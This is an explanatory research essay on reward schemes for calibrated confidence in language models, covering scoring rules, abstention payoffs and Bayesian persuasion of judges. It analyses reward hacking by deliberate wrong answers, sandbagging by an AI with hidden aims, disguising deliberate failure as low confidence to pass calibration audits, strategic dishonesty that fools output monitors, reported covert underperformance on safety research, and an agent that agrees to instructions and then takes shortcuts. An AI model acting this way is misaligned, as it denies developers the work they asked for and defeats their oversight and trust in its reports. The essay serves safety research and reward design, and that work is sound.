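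He and colleagues were training a model to answer only if its chance of being right exceeded a confidence target in the user's prompt. An earlier attempt with GRPO had produced a model that behaved the same way whatever the target. They removed the division and shrank the rewards for high targets as training went on, so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that their 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% that the highest target required.

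Stated confidence can take many values, so GRPO probably removes less of the signal from a Brier reward. Tan and colleagues left out the division anyway, because earlier work had linked it to overconfidence.

### From a stated number to tone and detail

In all these experiments, a computer read the model's confidence directly from its output. But v depends on the whole answer, so it can differ from that confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates the confidence a model has internally, the confidence its words express and the confidence a reader perceives. A reward on the stated number aims to align the first two, but it doesn't ensure that the third matches them.

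In an extreme example from Tan and colleagues, a model's average confidence settled near 0.1 in some training runs even as its accuracy improved. One response gave a correct answer and explained that a source directly supported it, but stated a confidence of 10 out of 100. The researchers think the model was using a scale of 0 to 10, and the problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs. A person reading that explanation would probably have believed the answer, but the reward treated the model's confidence as only 10%.

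The same mathematics applies to tone, provided the reward uses the reader's actual belief. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B this way. The model wrote a paragraph on a topic, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer. This is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to the reader's forecast, so the model could express its confidence with a percentage, a phrase such as "I am certain that" or a list of alternatives.

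Before this stage, Band and colleagues had taught the model to express doubt. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic, had another model summarize them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and trained the model on the summaries. In tests with people and with simulated readers, the final model was about as accurate as models trained for factual accuracy, and much better calibrated. Calibration also improved on scientific questions and biographies, which the model had not trained on. But Band and colleagues define calibration relative to a particular reader, so a paragraph that gives one reader an accurate belief may mislead another.

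It is harder for an AI to sound exactly as sure as it is when it has few ways to express confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score to a fixed set of confidence levels and proves that the best choice is the level closest to the true probability. With 101 levels, that choice is very close to the true probability. But the judge from the first section has only two reactions, assigning a probability of 0.82 to firm answers and 0.18 to hedged ones. Under the Brier-based scheme, an AI facing this judge should sound firm whenever p is above 0.5, the midpoint of the two. The linear scheme has the same cut-off, so with only these two reactions available, the proper rule produces the same behaviour as the rule it was meant to replace.

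People also assign widely varying numbers to the same probability expressions, according to decades of research described in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the average human reading of each hedge to choose one that matches the model's confidence. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, instead treat each hedge as a distribution of the probabilities that readers might perceive.

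The Brier-based scheme shows what the average leaves out. If readers' beliefs after a phrase have average m and standard deviation s, the AI's expected reward is

p² − (m − p)² − s².

Disagreement among readers therefore lowers the AI's reward even if their average interpretation is exactly right. Suppose p is 0.7 and readers take "probably" to mean 0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The disagreement lowers the reward by 0.0225. A statement of "65%" that every reader takes literally lowers it by only 0.0025, despite being slightly wrong. Rewarding the AI based on readers' beliefs thus favours numbers and widely understood phrases over vague ones, sometimes even when the clear statement is slightly off and the vague one is right on average.

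The amount of detail is harder to correct for, because readers may not treat it as a statement about confidence. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites evidence that longer explanations make users more confident in an answer whether or not the model is accurate. A model could honestly state 60% confidence but add a page of argument that leaves its reader 80% confident. A reward based on the stated number would not detect this gap, but one based on the reader's belief would, and the model could then get more reward by cutting the explanation or making its doubts more prominent. However, the reader in training is usually another model, and if length affects that model less than it affects people, the trained AI will still leave people too confident.

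## When does an AI gain by answering wrongly on purpose or holding back?

Proper scoring rules treat the AI's chance of being right as fixed. But the AI also chooses its answer, and it can usually find one that it knows is wrong. If it gives that answer and the judge becomes certain that it is wrong, the AI has conveyed perfectly accurate confidence. Rewarding only accurate confidence can therefore favor a deliberately wrong answer over an honest attempt at a hard question.

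Suppose the AI's best answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. Under Brier's own score it does best to show v = 0.6, which earns on average

0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × (−0.36) = −0.24.

A deliberately wrong answer shown at v = 0 earns exactly 0, so the AI earns more by giving one than by giving its best answer. The table compares the two under other schemes, with the best answer shown at whichever v earns the AI the most.

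| Scheme | f(v) | g(v) | Best answer, p = 0.6 | Deliberate error, v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −(1 − v)² | −v² | −0.24 | 0 |
| Brier-based (Brier score plus 1 if right) | 1 − (1 − v)² | −v² | 0.36 | 0 |
| Correctness plus log | 1 + ln v | ln(1 − v) | −0.07 | 0 |
| Combined | v | 1 − v | 0.6 | 1 |
| Linear penalty | v | −v | 0.2 | 0 |

The combined scheme creates the strongest incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. It gives a reward of 1 when the judge accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so an AI can collect 1 every time by giving an obviously wrong answer. Trying to answer correctly matches that only if the AI is certain its answer is right, and it is usually much easier to be certain that an answer is wrong. Changing g from 1 − v to −v removes this incentive without changing the best way to present any given answer.

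To gain by answering wrongly on purpose, the AI needs an answer that it knows is wrong. This is easy on an open question, where it can name a fruit when asked for a capital city. On a yes-or-no question, an AI that gives "yes" a 0.6 chance must give "no" a 0.4 chance, and under the combined scheme both answers earn 0.6. A forced choice between two options therefore removes the gain, unless the AI can leave the question blank and have that count as wrong. The protection weakens as the number of options grows, because the AI can pick the least likely one.

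### The best-effort condition

To rule out deliberate errors, a designer needs a scheme under which a higher chance of being right always raises the AI's best expected reward. Tan and colleagues call this property best effort. Under a proper rule the AI shows v = p, so its best expected reward is

W(p) = p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p).

Differentiating gives

W′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p)].

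The expression in square brackets is the slope of the expected reward with respect to v at the honest value, and properness makes that slope zero. This leaves

W′(p) = f(p) − g(p).

Becoming slightly more likely to be right replaces a little of the reward for a wrong answer with the reward for a right one, so it pays whenever f is above g. As v rises, f never falls and g never rises under the schemes in Tan and colleagues' theorem, which makes the gap smallest at v = 0. The designer therefore has to check only that

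f(0) ≥ g(0).

The theorem's third condition is that when the judge fully doubts an answer, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

Someone who cares about the judge's accuracy will prefer a rejected wrong answer to a rejected right one, because the judge made a mistake only in the second case. But if the reward follows this preference, the AI has a reason to answer wrongly whenever it expects rejection. Avoiding this means rewarding rejected wrong answers no more than rejected right ones, though the designer can still penalize unconvincing wrong answers less than convincing ones.

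The original Brier score fails the test because f(0) is −1 and g(0) is 0. Adding 1 for a correct answer makes the two equal. Damani and colleagues had already proved a version of this result for schemes that add a fixed bonus for correctness to a proper score. They also showed that no finite bonus works at every p for the logarithmic rule, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as v approaches zero. Under the logarithmic rule with a bonus of 1, the AI scores better by giving up than by making an honest attempt whenever p is below about 0.65. A bonus of 5 lowers that threshold to about 0.02, but the AI still gains by failing on some very hard questions.

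Another remedy is to rule out extreme confidence values. Tan and colleagues kept the bonus at 1 and multiplied the logarithmic terms by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. The best-effort condition then holds for every v above 1/203, which is just below the lowest confidence their models could state.

### What models learned to do

Damani and colleagues first tested the problem on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with hidden probabilities, and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, which was never right, with a confidence of 0. After training with the correctness-plus-log reward, the model chose −1 almost every time. Its accuracy and calibration error were both 0. With the Brier-based reward, its accuracy was 34.4% and its calibration error was 0.02.

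The prompt in that game mentioned the escape. When the same researchers used the correctness-plus-log reward on HotpotQA, the model didn't collapse, and its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier-based reward. But every test question included both paragraphs needed to answer it, while many training questions did not, so the test could have missed a model that gave up only when information was missing.

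Tan and colleagues looked for deliberate errors and refusals to answer, which they call confidence reward hacking. Their version of HotpotQA removed two of the ten paragraphs supplied with each question. Easy questions kept both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, medium questions kept one, and hard questions kept neither. The table shows the accuracy of their 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model after training. Double-weight Brier gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts twice the squared error, so giving up scores better than trying whenever p, the probability of a correct answer, is below 0.5.

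| Scheme | Easy | Medium | Hard | All questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 42.0% | 0.55 |
| Brier-based | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 41.7% | 0.06 |
| Double-weight Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 28.6% | 0.04 |
| Correctness plus log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 0.02 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.005 |

As the theory predicts, the losses were largest on hard questions. Compared with training on correctness alone, training with double-weight Brier gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones. By the end of training under such schemes, some responses gave "Unknown" as the answer, with a confidence of 0. The log scheme with the smaller weight avoided the problem and reached 41.9% accuracy overall.

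Calibration error can't serve as a warning here, because it falls when it should rise. The model that answered nothing correctly had the lowest calibration error in the table, so a developer who chose among these schemes by calibration alone would pick it.

Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy may rise during training while the model abandons some questions, and their results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model illustrate this. Training on correctness plus log raised the model's overall accuracy from 31.5% to 33.3%, but accuracy rose only on easy questions, from 53.9% to 62.8%, and fell slightly on medium and hard ones. Training on correctness alone raised overall accuracy to 43.7%. According to a second model that judged the responses, the log-trained version declined to answer 66% of the hard questions, compared with 6% for the version trained on correctness alone.

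Whether a model gives up on answering correctly also depends on how difficult the questions are for it. On DeepMath's advanced problems, double-weight Brier and correctness plus log both reduced the Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy from 42% to almost zero. On BigMath and the original HotpotQA, the model answered about two thirds of the questions correctly after ordinary training. Double-weight Brier lowered its accuracy on both by less than one percentage point, and correctness plus log lowered it by 4 points on BigMath and 1 point on HotpotQA.

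However, the theory doesn't predict every case. On the hardest third of BigMath, the model trained on correctness alone was right only 32% of the time, so the model trained with double-weight Brier had good reason to abandon many of those questions, but it abandoned hardly any. It was still overconfident on them and may not have recognized which ones to drop. Reinforcement learning also strengthens only what a model already tries, so a model that never offers a hopeless answer with zero confidence can't learn that doing so is rewarded.

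The results for Google's small Gemma 4 model are harder to explain. Double-weight Brier reduced its accuracy to 29.8% on the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, but with correctness plus log it reached 42.0%, about the same as with the Brier-based scheme. The theory predicts the opposite order, since giving up is the better strategy on more questions under the log scheme. This model had only 60 training steps, compared with 500 for Qwen 2.5, so chance differences in what it tried early on may have strongly affected the result. Tan and colleagues show that a bad incentive can badly reduce a model's accuracy, but they leave the question of when hacking appears to future work, and their experiments give no reliable way to predict which models will act on the incentive.

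Damani and colleagues also tried to avoid this danger while using the Brier score alone. They started with a model already trained for correctness and rewarded it only for calibration. When the reward affected the whole response, the model collapsed into empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When it affected only the analysis of uncertainty and the stated confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08. Training can't make an answer worse if it never adjusts the part of the response that contains the answer. This separation is harder when a judge reads the whole response, because the argument that produces an answer also persuades the judge. Developers could instead freeze one model that answers and train another to present its answers.

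### Paying for "I don't know"

In Tan and colleagues' scoring, a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so "I don't know" gets the same score as an invented falsehood shown at v = 0. The falsehood is worse for readers, because even if the training judge dismisses it, it may still fool someone more trusting.

To separate the two, a developer can give abstention its own payoff. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose choosing a confidence threshold t and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An AI that answers then earns on average

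p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so an AI that is 85% sure should decline. A deliberate error costs the same 9 points and is never worthwhile, because the AI can abstain for free.

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading corresponds to t = 0, so a wrong answer loses no points. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best choice for an AI that thinks it has any chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They worry mainly that this grading teaches models to bluff, which is the opposite failure from giving up.

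A scheme that uses a judge can also reward abstention. Under the Brier-based scheme, an honest attempt earns p² on average, so an AI that gets 0.25 for abstaining should abstain whenever p is below 0.5. It also has no reason to make an obvious error on purpose, since that would earn 0. This approach doesn't work for the combined scheme, where an obvious error already earns the maximum of 1. The reward for abstaining would have to be at least 1, and the AI would then never gain by answering.

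Kalai and colleagues' instructions state the confidence threshold for answering, t, so a developer can vary it to check whether a refusal reflects a lack of confidence. As t rises, a model should decline more questions and make fewer errors on the rest. At t = 0, wrong answers lose no points, so the model should always guess. If it still declines, it either hasn't understood the instructions or has some other reason for holding back.

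### When caution becomes timidity

An AI that declines a question because its confidence is below a stated threshold is doing what the developer asked. A timid AI, by contrast, gives up when it could do better by trying. Nothing rewards it for being wrong, but the reward for trying is too small to outweigh the safety of giving up.

Heavy penalties for false confidence can have this effect even if a scheme meets the best-effort condition. With Kalai and colleagues' payoffs and t = 0.9, an AI does best by abstaining, which earns 0, whether its chance of being right is 0.2 or 0.8. Learning to raise that chance from 0.2 to 0.8 is a large improvement that doesn't change its best expected reward. The linear scheme with g(v) = −9v has the same cut-off and the same effect.

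Damani and colleagues raise a related concern that a model trained to abstain on difficult questions may stop attempting them and so never learn to solve them. They trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they then told it never to abstain, it answered 62.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly, only about a point below the model trained on correctness alone. The concern is plausible, but this experiment gives little evidence for it. The harm to calibration was clearer. The model's calibration error was 0.31, ten times that of the Brier-based model, because a model trained with a single threshold learns only whether its chance of being right is above or below that threshold.

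A scheme can also weaken the incentive to improve without removing it. The Brier-log hybrid gives a reward of v for a right answer and v + ln(1 − v) for a wrong one. Both rewards are zero at v = 0, so the scheme passes the best-effort test, but the best expected reward rises very slowly when p is small. The table shows what an AI gains by improving its chance of being right on a hard question and on an easy one.

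| Scheme | From p = 0.2 to 0.3 | From p = 0.8 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Brier-based | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Both calibrated schemes shift the incentive from hard questions to easy ones, the hybrid more strongly. This may help explain, along with the cause Tan and colleagues suggest, why the hybrid lost so much accuracy on DeepMath but almost none on the easier BigMath problems.

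A larger bonus for correctness counteracts timidity. Adding a constant b to f adds b to the slope of W at every p, so each increase in p earns more reward. But the confidence term then makes up a smaller share of the reward, so training noise can more easily hide it.

### An AI with aims beyond the reward

So far the AI has cared only about its reward. Suppose it also wants some task to fail, perhaps because success would lead to closer monitoring or because it objects to the work. It might then sandbag, meaning deliberately perform below its ability. By sandbagging, it gives up W(p) − g(0), the difference between its best honest reward and what it earns for an obvious failure.

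If an AI has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at a task, sandbagging reduces its expected reward by 0.9 when only correctness is rewarded and by 0.81 under the Brier-based scheme. At a 0.3 chance, the reductions are 0.3 and 0.09. The Brier-based scheme therefore meets the best-effort condition but still leaves the AI with much less to lose by failing on hard tasks, where developers are least able to tell that it could have done better. Under the combined scheme, the AI expects more reward from failing than from trying whenever its chance of success, p, is strictly between 0 and 1, even before counting whatever else it gains from the failure.

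Low confidence also makes deliberate failure harder to detect. A deliberately wrong answer that the AI presents as shaky looks just like an honest failure presented the same way, which is what the training encourages. A calibration audit would find no problem, because answers shown at very low confidence really are almost always wrong. The developer would need separate evidence of what the AI can do, such as its results on similar tasks under a different reward. A capable AI might recognize that comparison and underperform on those tasks too.

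These schemes do protect against an AI whose plan depends on someone believing the wrong answer. An AI that wants a reviewer to accept faulty code has to make the code convincing. If it has a 0.9 chance of writing correct code, doing this under the Brier-based scheme reduces its reward by 1.81. It gives up the 0.81 it could have earned honestly and takes a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer that the judge fully believes. It loses less than half as much by failing openly. The scheme thus pushes an AI with hidden aims away from deceptive sabotage and towards withholding effort. This is often a good trade, but it helps less when the work itself is urgent, as safety research may be.

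Models already produce convincing wrong answers on purpose in some circumstances. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with output that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors that make it harmless. The models did this even when they had other options, and more capable models did it better. Their responses fooled every output-based monitor tested, although simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations could reliably detect the deception. The finding shows that a model can know how to produce a correct answer and still give a plausible wrong one without being explicitly rewarded for it, though many people would approve of the motive here.

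OpenAI's November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* describes something closer to sandbagging. On matched coding tasks, the company's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when the prompt presented the work as safety research and about 16% when the prompt presented it as capabilities research. The model did not flag its weaker work as weak. Every scheme in this section's first table would have rewarded it for admitting that a wrong answer was weak, but it could have earned that reward without completing any more of the work.

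## What does an AI reveal when the judge knows how it presents its answers?

The results about scoring rules and deliberate errors assumed a credulous judge. A Bayesian judge who knows how the AI presents its answers adjusts for it, so the AI can no longer choose v separately for each answer. It can only choose a policy for presenting answers, and the judge's beliefs follow from that policy by Bayes' rule.

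Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the standard model of this situation. A sender publicly commits to a policy that determines what the receiver will see in each case. The receiver sees the result, updates its beliefs correctly and acts. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants convictions, facing a court that convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which questions to ask, but must report whatever they show. The court knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty, yet the prosecutor can get 60% of all defendants convicted.

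### How 60% of answers win acceptance when 30% are right

Using the same numbers, suppose an AI rewarded only for approval answers 100 questions, gets 30 right and knows which ones. It gets a reward of 1 for each answer the judge accepts, and the judge accepts an answer when v is at least 0.5. The AI can present each answer firmly or with a hedge.

| Policy | v after a firm answer | v after a hedged answer | Answers accepted | Judge's correct decisions |
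|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm for every answer | 0.3 | – | 0 | 70 |
| Firm for right answers only | 1 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Firm for all 30 right answers and 30 of the 70 wrong ones | 0.5 | 0 | 60 | 70 |

The last policy is the best the AI can do. The judge knows that every hedged answer is wrong and that half of the firm ones are, but still accepts the firm answers because accepting them is no worse than rejecting them. If the AI presented one more wrong answer firmly, v would fall below 0.5 and the judge would reject every firm answer. If it hedged a right answer, it would lose an acceptance and gain nothing.

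The averaging rule from the first section limits what the AI can achieve. Here 60% of answers leave the judge with a belief of 0.5 and 40% with a belief of 0, which averages to the prior of 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit, so for any set of beliefs that averages to the prior, some policy produces it. To leave a share s of all answers at belief v, the AI gives the same presentation to a fraction s · v/0.3 of its right answers and s · (1 − v)/0.7 of its wrong ones. For s = 0.6 and v = 0.5, the AI gives that presentation to all the right answers and three sevenths of the wrong ones.

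The judge gains nothing from reading these presentations, because rejecting all 100 answers unread would also produce 70 correct decisions. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) proves that the same is true for any number of independent questions when the AI only wants as many acceptances as possible. Part of the proof is that a right answer can add both an acceptance and a correct decision, while a wrong answer adds exactly one of them. With 30 right answers out of 100, acceptances and correct decisions can therefore total at most 130. If the AI gets 60 acceptances, the judge can make at most 70 correct decisions.

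The judge can do better if the questions are related, so that one answer being right makes another more or less likely to be right. The judge may then learn something about the other answers from a presentation chosen to get one accepted. But Yachbes and Tardos show that this closes at most half the gap between the judge's accuracy without reading and perfect accuracy. A judge who is 70% accurate without reading could reach no more than 85%, and may gain nothing. The largest gain they demonstrate, in an example with six related questions, is about 26%.

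### Reading the best policy off a graph

The AI can produce any beliefs that average to the prior, so it must choose the most rewarding ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow find these with a graph of the sender's average payoff at each belief. For the approval-seeking AI, this payoff is 0 until v reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1.

A policy that produces two beliefs corresponds to a straight line between two points on the graph, and its average payoff is the height of that line at the prior. The line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) has a height of 0.6 at a prior of 0.3, which is the AI's 60% acceptance rate. The highest such points across all priors form the concave envelope, the lowest curve that is never below the graph and never bends upwards. Here, the envelope is 2v until v = 0.5 and stays at 1 after that.

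The shape of the graph often settles the matter without any calculation:

- If it bends upwards everywhere (is strictly convex), every line between two of its points lies above it. Spreading beliefs apart always pays, so the AI does best to reveal everything it knows.
- If it bends downwards everywhere (is strictly concave), the lines lie below it, and the AI does best to present everything alike.
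- If it is straight, every policy earns the same.

The AI's incentives depend on how the judge's approval determines its reward. If the reward is v itself, the graph is straight, and the AI earns 0.3 per answer on average however it presents its answers, because it can't change the judge's average belief. The incentive to mix wrong answers with right ones therefore came from the judge's cut-off. Diminishing returns would instead give the AI a reason to present every answer alike. If the reward were the square root of v, doing so would earn about 0.55 per answer, while full revelation would earn only 0.3.

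### Rewards that depend on the truth

A reward scheme with separate payments for right and wrong answers fits into the same graph. When a Bayesian judge holds belief v after a presentation, a share v of the answers presented that way really are right. The AI's average reward for those answers is therefore

W(v) = v · f(v) + (1 − v) · g(v).

This is the formula behind the best-effort condition, with v in place of p. The table gives its shape for the schemes from earlier sections.

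| Scheme | W(v) | Shape | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | v | Straight | All equal |
| Convincingness only | v | Straight | All equal |
| Brier-based | v² | Convex | Full revelation |
| Linear penalty: f = v, g = −v | 2v² − v | Convex | Full revelation |
| Combined: f = v, g = 1 − v | 2v² − 2v + 1 | Convex | Full revelation |

W is convex for every proper scoring rule. If an AI always showed the same v, its expected reward would be a straight line in p. Under a proper rule, showing v = p earns at least as much as showing any other v, so W equals the highest of these lines at each p. The maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex. If the rule is strictly proper, W is strictly convex and full revelation is the only best policy.

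Full revelation here means v equals p, since an AI unsure of an answer can't tell the judge whether that answer is right. Kamenica and Gentzkow allow for this by defining the facts of the case as the most the sender could find out.

The linear penalty is the surprising case, because the same penalty leads an AI to feign certainty when the judge is credulous. Suppose half of an AI's answers have a 0.6 chance of being right and half have a 0.9 chance. If the AI presents them all alike, a Bayesian judge assigns each v = 0.75, and the AI earns 0.375 on average. If the AI distinguishes the two kinds, it earns 0.12 on the weaker answers and 0.72 on the stronger ones, an average of 0.42. Exaggeration fails because the judge can no longer tell which answers to believe more.

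However, this depends on the AI keeping to its policy. Once the judge trusts the distinction, the AI could present a 0.6 answer as a 0.9 one and earn 0.18 instead of 0.12 under the linear penalty. Under the Brier-based scheme, the same exaggeration would lower its reward from 0.36 to 0.27. A proper rule therefore makes honesty the best choice for each answer as well as the best overall policy, while the linear penalty leads to honesty only if the AI commits to its policy.

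Even if the judge knows how the AI presents its answers, the combined scheme still gives the AI an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because the judge will be correctly certain that such an answer is wrong.

### When the judge can only accept or reject

Many judges don't report a belief. A reviewer merges a piece of code or sends it back, and the AI's reward depends on that decision. Suppose the AI earns 1 for an accepted right answer, loses d for an accepted wrong one and earns nothing for a rejected answer. The judge accepts when v is at least t. The graph is then flat at 0 below t, and from t upwards it is

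W(v) = v − d(1 − v).

The AI gains from having an answer accepted when v is above d/(1 + d), and a fully informed judge accepts the answer when v is at least t. These thresholds are equal when d = t/(1 − t), which is 1.5 for t = 0.6. If d is lower, the AI gains from having some answers accepted that a fully informed judge would reject, and if d is higher, it loses from having some answers accepted that such a judge would accept.

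Suppose half of an AI's answers are strong, with a 0.9 chance of being right, and half are weak, with a 0.4 chance. The judge's threshold is 0.6.

| Penalty d | AI breaks even at | AI's best policy | Answers accepted | Errors among accepted answers | Right answers rejected, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | Present both kinds alike | 100% | 35% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | Separate them | 50% | 10% | 20% |
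| 10 | 0.91 | Undersell as many as possible | About 17% | 10% | About 50% |

With a penalty of d = 0.5, even a weak answer earns the AI 0.1 on average if the judge accepts it. If the AI presents weak and strong answers alike, the judge gives each a 0.65 chance of being correct, which is just enough to accept it. The AI then earns an average of 0.475 per answer, compared with 0.425 if it presents the two kinds differently. So a penalty for convincing errors isn't enough to make an AI reveal its doubts. If the penalty is too small for the judge's purposes, the AI uses its strong answers to get the weak ones accepted.

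At d = 1.5, the AI loses 0.5 on average when the judge accepts a weak answer, so it separates weak answers from strong ones and earns 0.375 instead of 0.125. Any d between 2/3 and 9 would work in this example, because the AI would gain on average from accepted strong answers and lose on average from accepted weak ones, so its incentives would match the judge's. If answers came at every level of confidence, some would fall between the AI's cut-off and the judge's unless d matched t, and the AI would have a reason to make those hard to distinguish from others.

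Above d = 9, even an accepted strong answer loses reward on average, so the AI does best if the judge rejects everything. With a credulous judge, it could achieve this by making every answer look weak. A Bayesian judge's beliefs must average 0.65, however, so they can't all be below the 0.6 needed for acceptance. Of 600 answers, the AI can present all 300 weak ones and just under 200 strong ones in the same way, which leaves the judge's belief in each slightly below 0.6. The judge rejects those and accepts the other 100 or so. The averaging rule therefore limits how much the AI can understate its answers as well as how much it can exaggerate them, but the judge still rejects about 300 right answers.

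An AI that can also fail on purpose could get around this limit. If it deliberately gave wrong answers to slightly more than a quarter of the weak questions, its average would fall below 0.6. It could then present all its answers the same way, and the judge would reject them all. The extra failures would not lower its reward, because a rejected answer earns zero whether it is right or wrong.

### Does a trained model commit to a policy?

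Kamenica and Gentzkow give several examples of senders who really are committed. The law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to publish it. Kamenica's *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (2019) discusses school grades, which are closer to the case of an AI. A school may know each student's ability before it decides how to grade, but this doesn't matter if there are many students and employers know the grading policy.

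A model with frozen weights is similar to such a school. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats deployment with fixed weights as a commitment for this reason. Users can't inspect the model's policy, but they can learn it from its past answers to them and others.

But freezing a model commits it to a policy only after training has selected that policy, and training may not select policies the way the theory assumes. The prosecutor compares whole policies, allowing for how the court would interpret each one. Reinforcement learning usually compares several presentations of the same answer while the judge's reactions stay fixed. If a firm tone gets more reward on wrong answers today, training makes it more common, even if a judge would later learn to discount it. Finding the best policy against a Bayesian judge would require letting the judge relearn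 the AI's habits before scoring each change. A developer who compares whole releases by how users respond over several months comes closer to this.

Commitment can also be partial. Frechette (2017) describes a laboratory game in which a sender announces a policy, learns the colour of a ball and can then secretly revise the message. The message comes from the announced policy with probability ρ and from the revision otherwise. When ρ is 1, the game is Bayesian persuasion, and when ρ is 0, it is cheap talk, in which nothing binds the sender.

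In the approval example, an AI that can revise will present every wrong answer firmly. With ρ = 0.8, it does this for 14 of the 70 wrong answers. The AI can compensate by announcing a stricter policy that gives only another 16 wrong answers a firm tone, and still get 60 acceptances. This works until ρ falls to 4/7, or about 0.57. Below that, revisions alone make more than 30 wrong answers firm, and the judge rejects everything. A developer that sometimes changes its model without notice could thus keep the full benefit of its reputation as the changes become more frequent, then lose it suddenly.

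A judge may not know a model's policy even if the model is fully committed to it. In the first section's example, 54 of 66 firm answers were right, but with a sample that small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Real presentations also vary in tone, length, detail and wording, and their meaning may change between subjects, so few past answers closely match a new one.

More seriously, a judge can learn how a model presents right and wrong answers only where someone has checked them. On questions without an answer key, the judge has to assume that a firm tone means what it meant elsewhere. The judge can't rely on the model's own account of its policy instead, because that account may not match what the model does. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4 to open files one at a time, and in all ten sessions it agreed and then took a shortcut.

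Kamenica and Gentzkow's result is still useful when commitment fails, because they prove that a sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other communication game with the same rational receiver. The 60% acceptance rate is therefore the most an approval-seeking AI could get from a Bayesian judge under any rules of communication. A higher rate would mean the judge was making mistakes.

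### Language models in persuasion games

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built persuasion games from existing collections of debates and arguments. One model tried to move another, the receiver, towards supporting a claim, and got a higher reward the closer the receiver's final stance was to the target. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 shifted receivers further. Cheng and You then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, which made it about as persuasive as much larger models. Its improvement carried over to receivers it hadn't trained against.

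These experiments use the theory's terms, but their receiver, unlike the theory's judge, doesn't know the sender's policy. The receiver stayed fixed during training and was given the message, the prior and the possible actions, but not the policy, so it couldn't discount a persuasive style that the sender used for every claim. A Bayesian receiver's average belief would not move, so a sender could gain consistently only by pushing the receiver's belief across the thresholds between stances. In these experiments, the gains could equally come from credulity, and the design doesn't separate the two explanations. The researchers asked 45 people to review 149 conversations and found that the receiver's changes of mind were mostly reasonable in direction and size. But a change that looks reasonable in one conversation can still reflect too much trust in a sender who argues that way every time.

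In another experiment, the persuader stated its policy during the conversation. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car seller who tells the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, the seller has an 80% chance of lying about it and a 20% chance of being honest. The buyer can then work out how much to trust a favourable description. When the researchers gave the persuader the relevant probabilities and payoffs, GPT-5 won acceptance in 98% of cases by spelling out this calculation, 86% by making the same argument in everyday language, and 63% with a simple persuasive approach. When the models had to infer the probabilities and payoffs themselves, the figures were 93%, 96% and 83% respectively.

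The researchers present this as Bayesian persuasion without prior commitment, but nothing holds the seller to the announced rates. A seller who always lies could give the same 80% figure, and a Bayesian buyer would take that into account. The high acceptance rates suggest that listeners treated an unverifiable statement about the seller's honesty as binding, but they don't show whether the listeners were right to accept. This possibility is worrying in an AI trained to seem honest about its errors, because admitting some unreliability could itself persuade people to trust it.

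### Several AIs with different aims

A second AI can supply what the first leaves out. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) studies senders who choose their policies at the same time. Each can add to what the judge learns but can't take away what another has revealed. An outcome is therefore stable only if no sender would gain by revealing more at any of the judge's resulting beliefs. On the graph, every sender's payoff must touch its own envelope at each of those beliefs.

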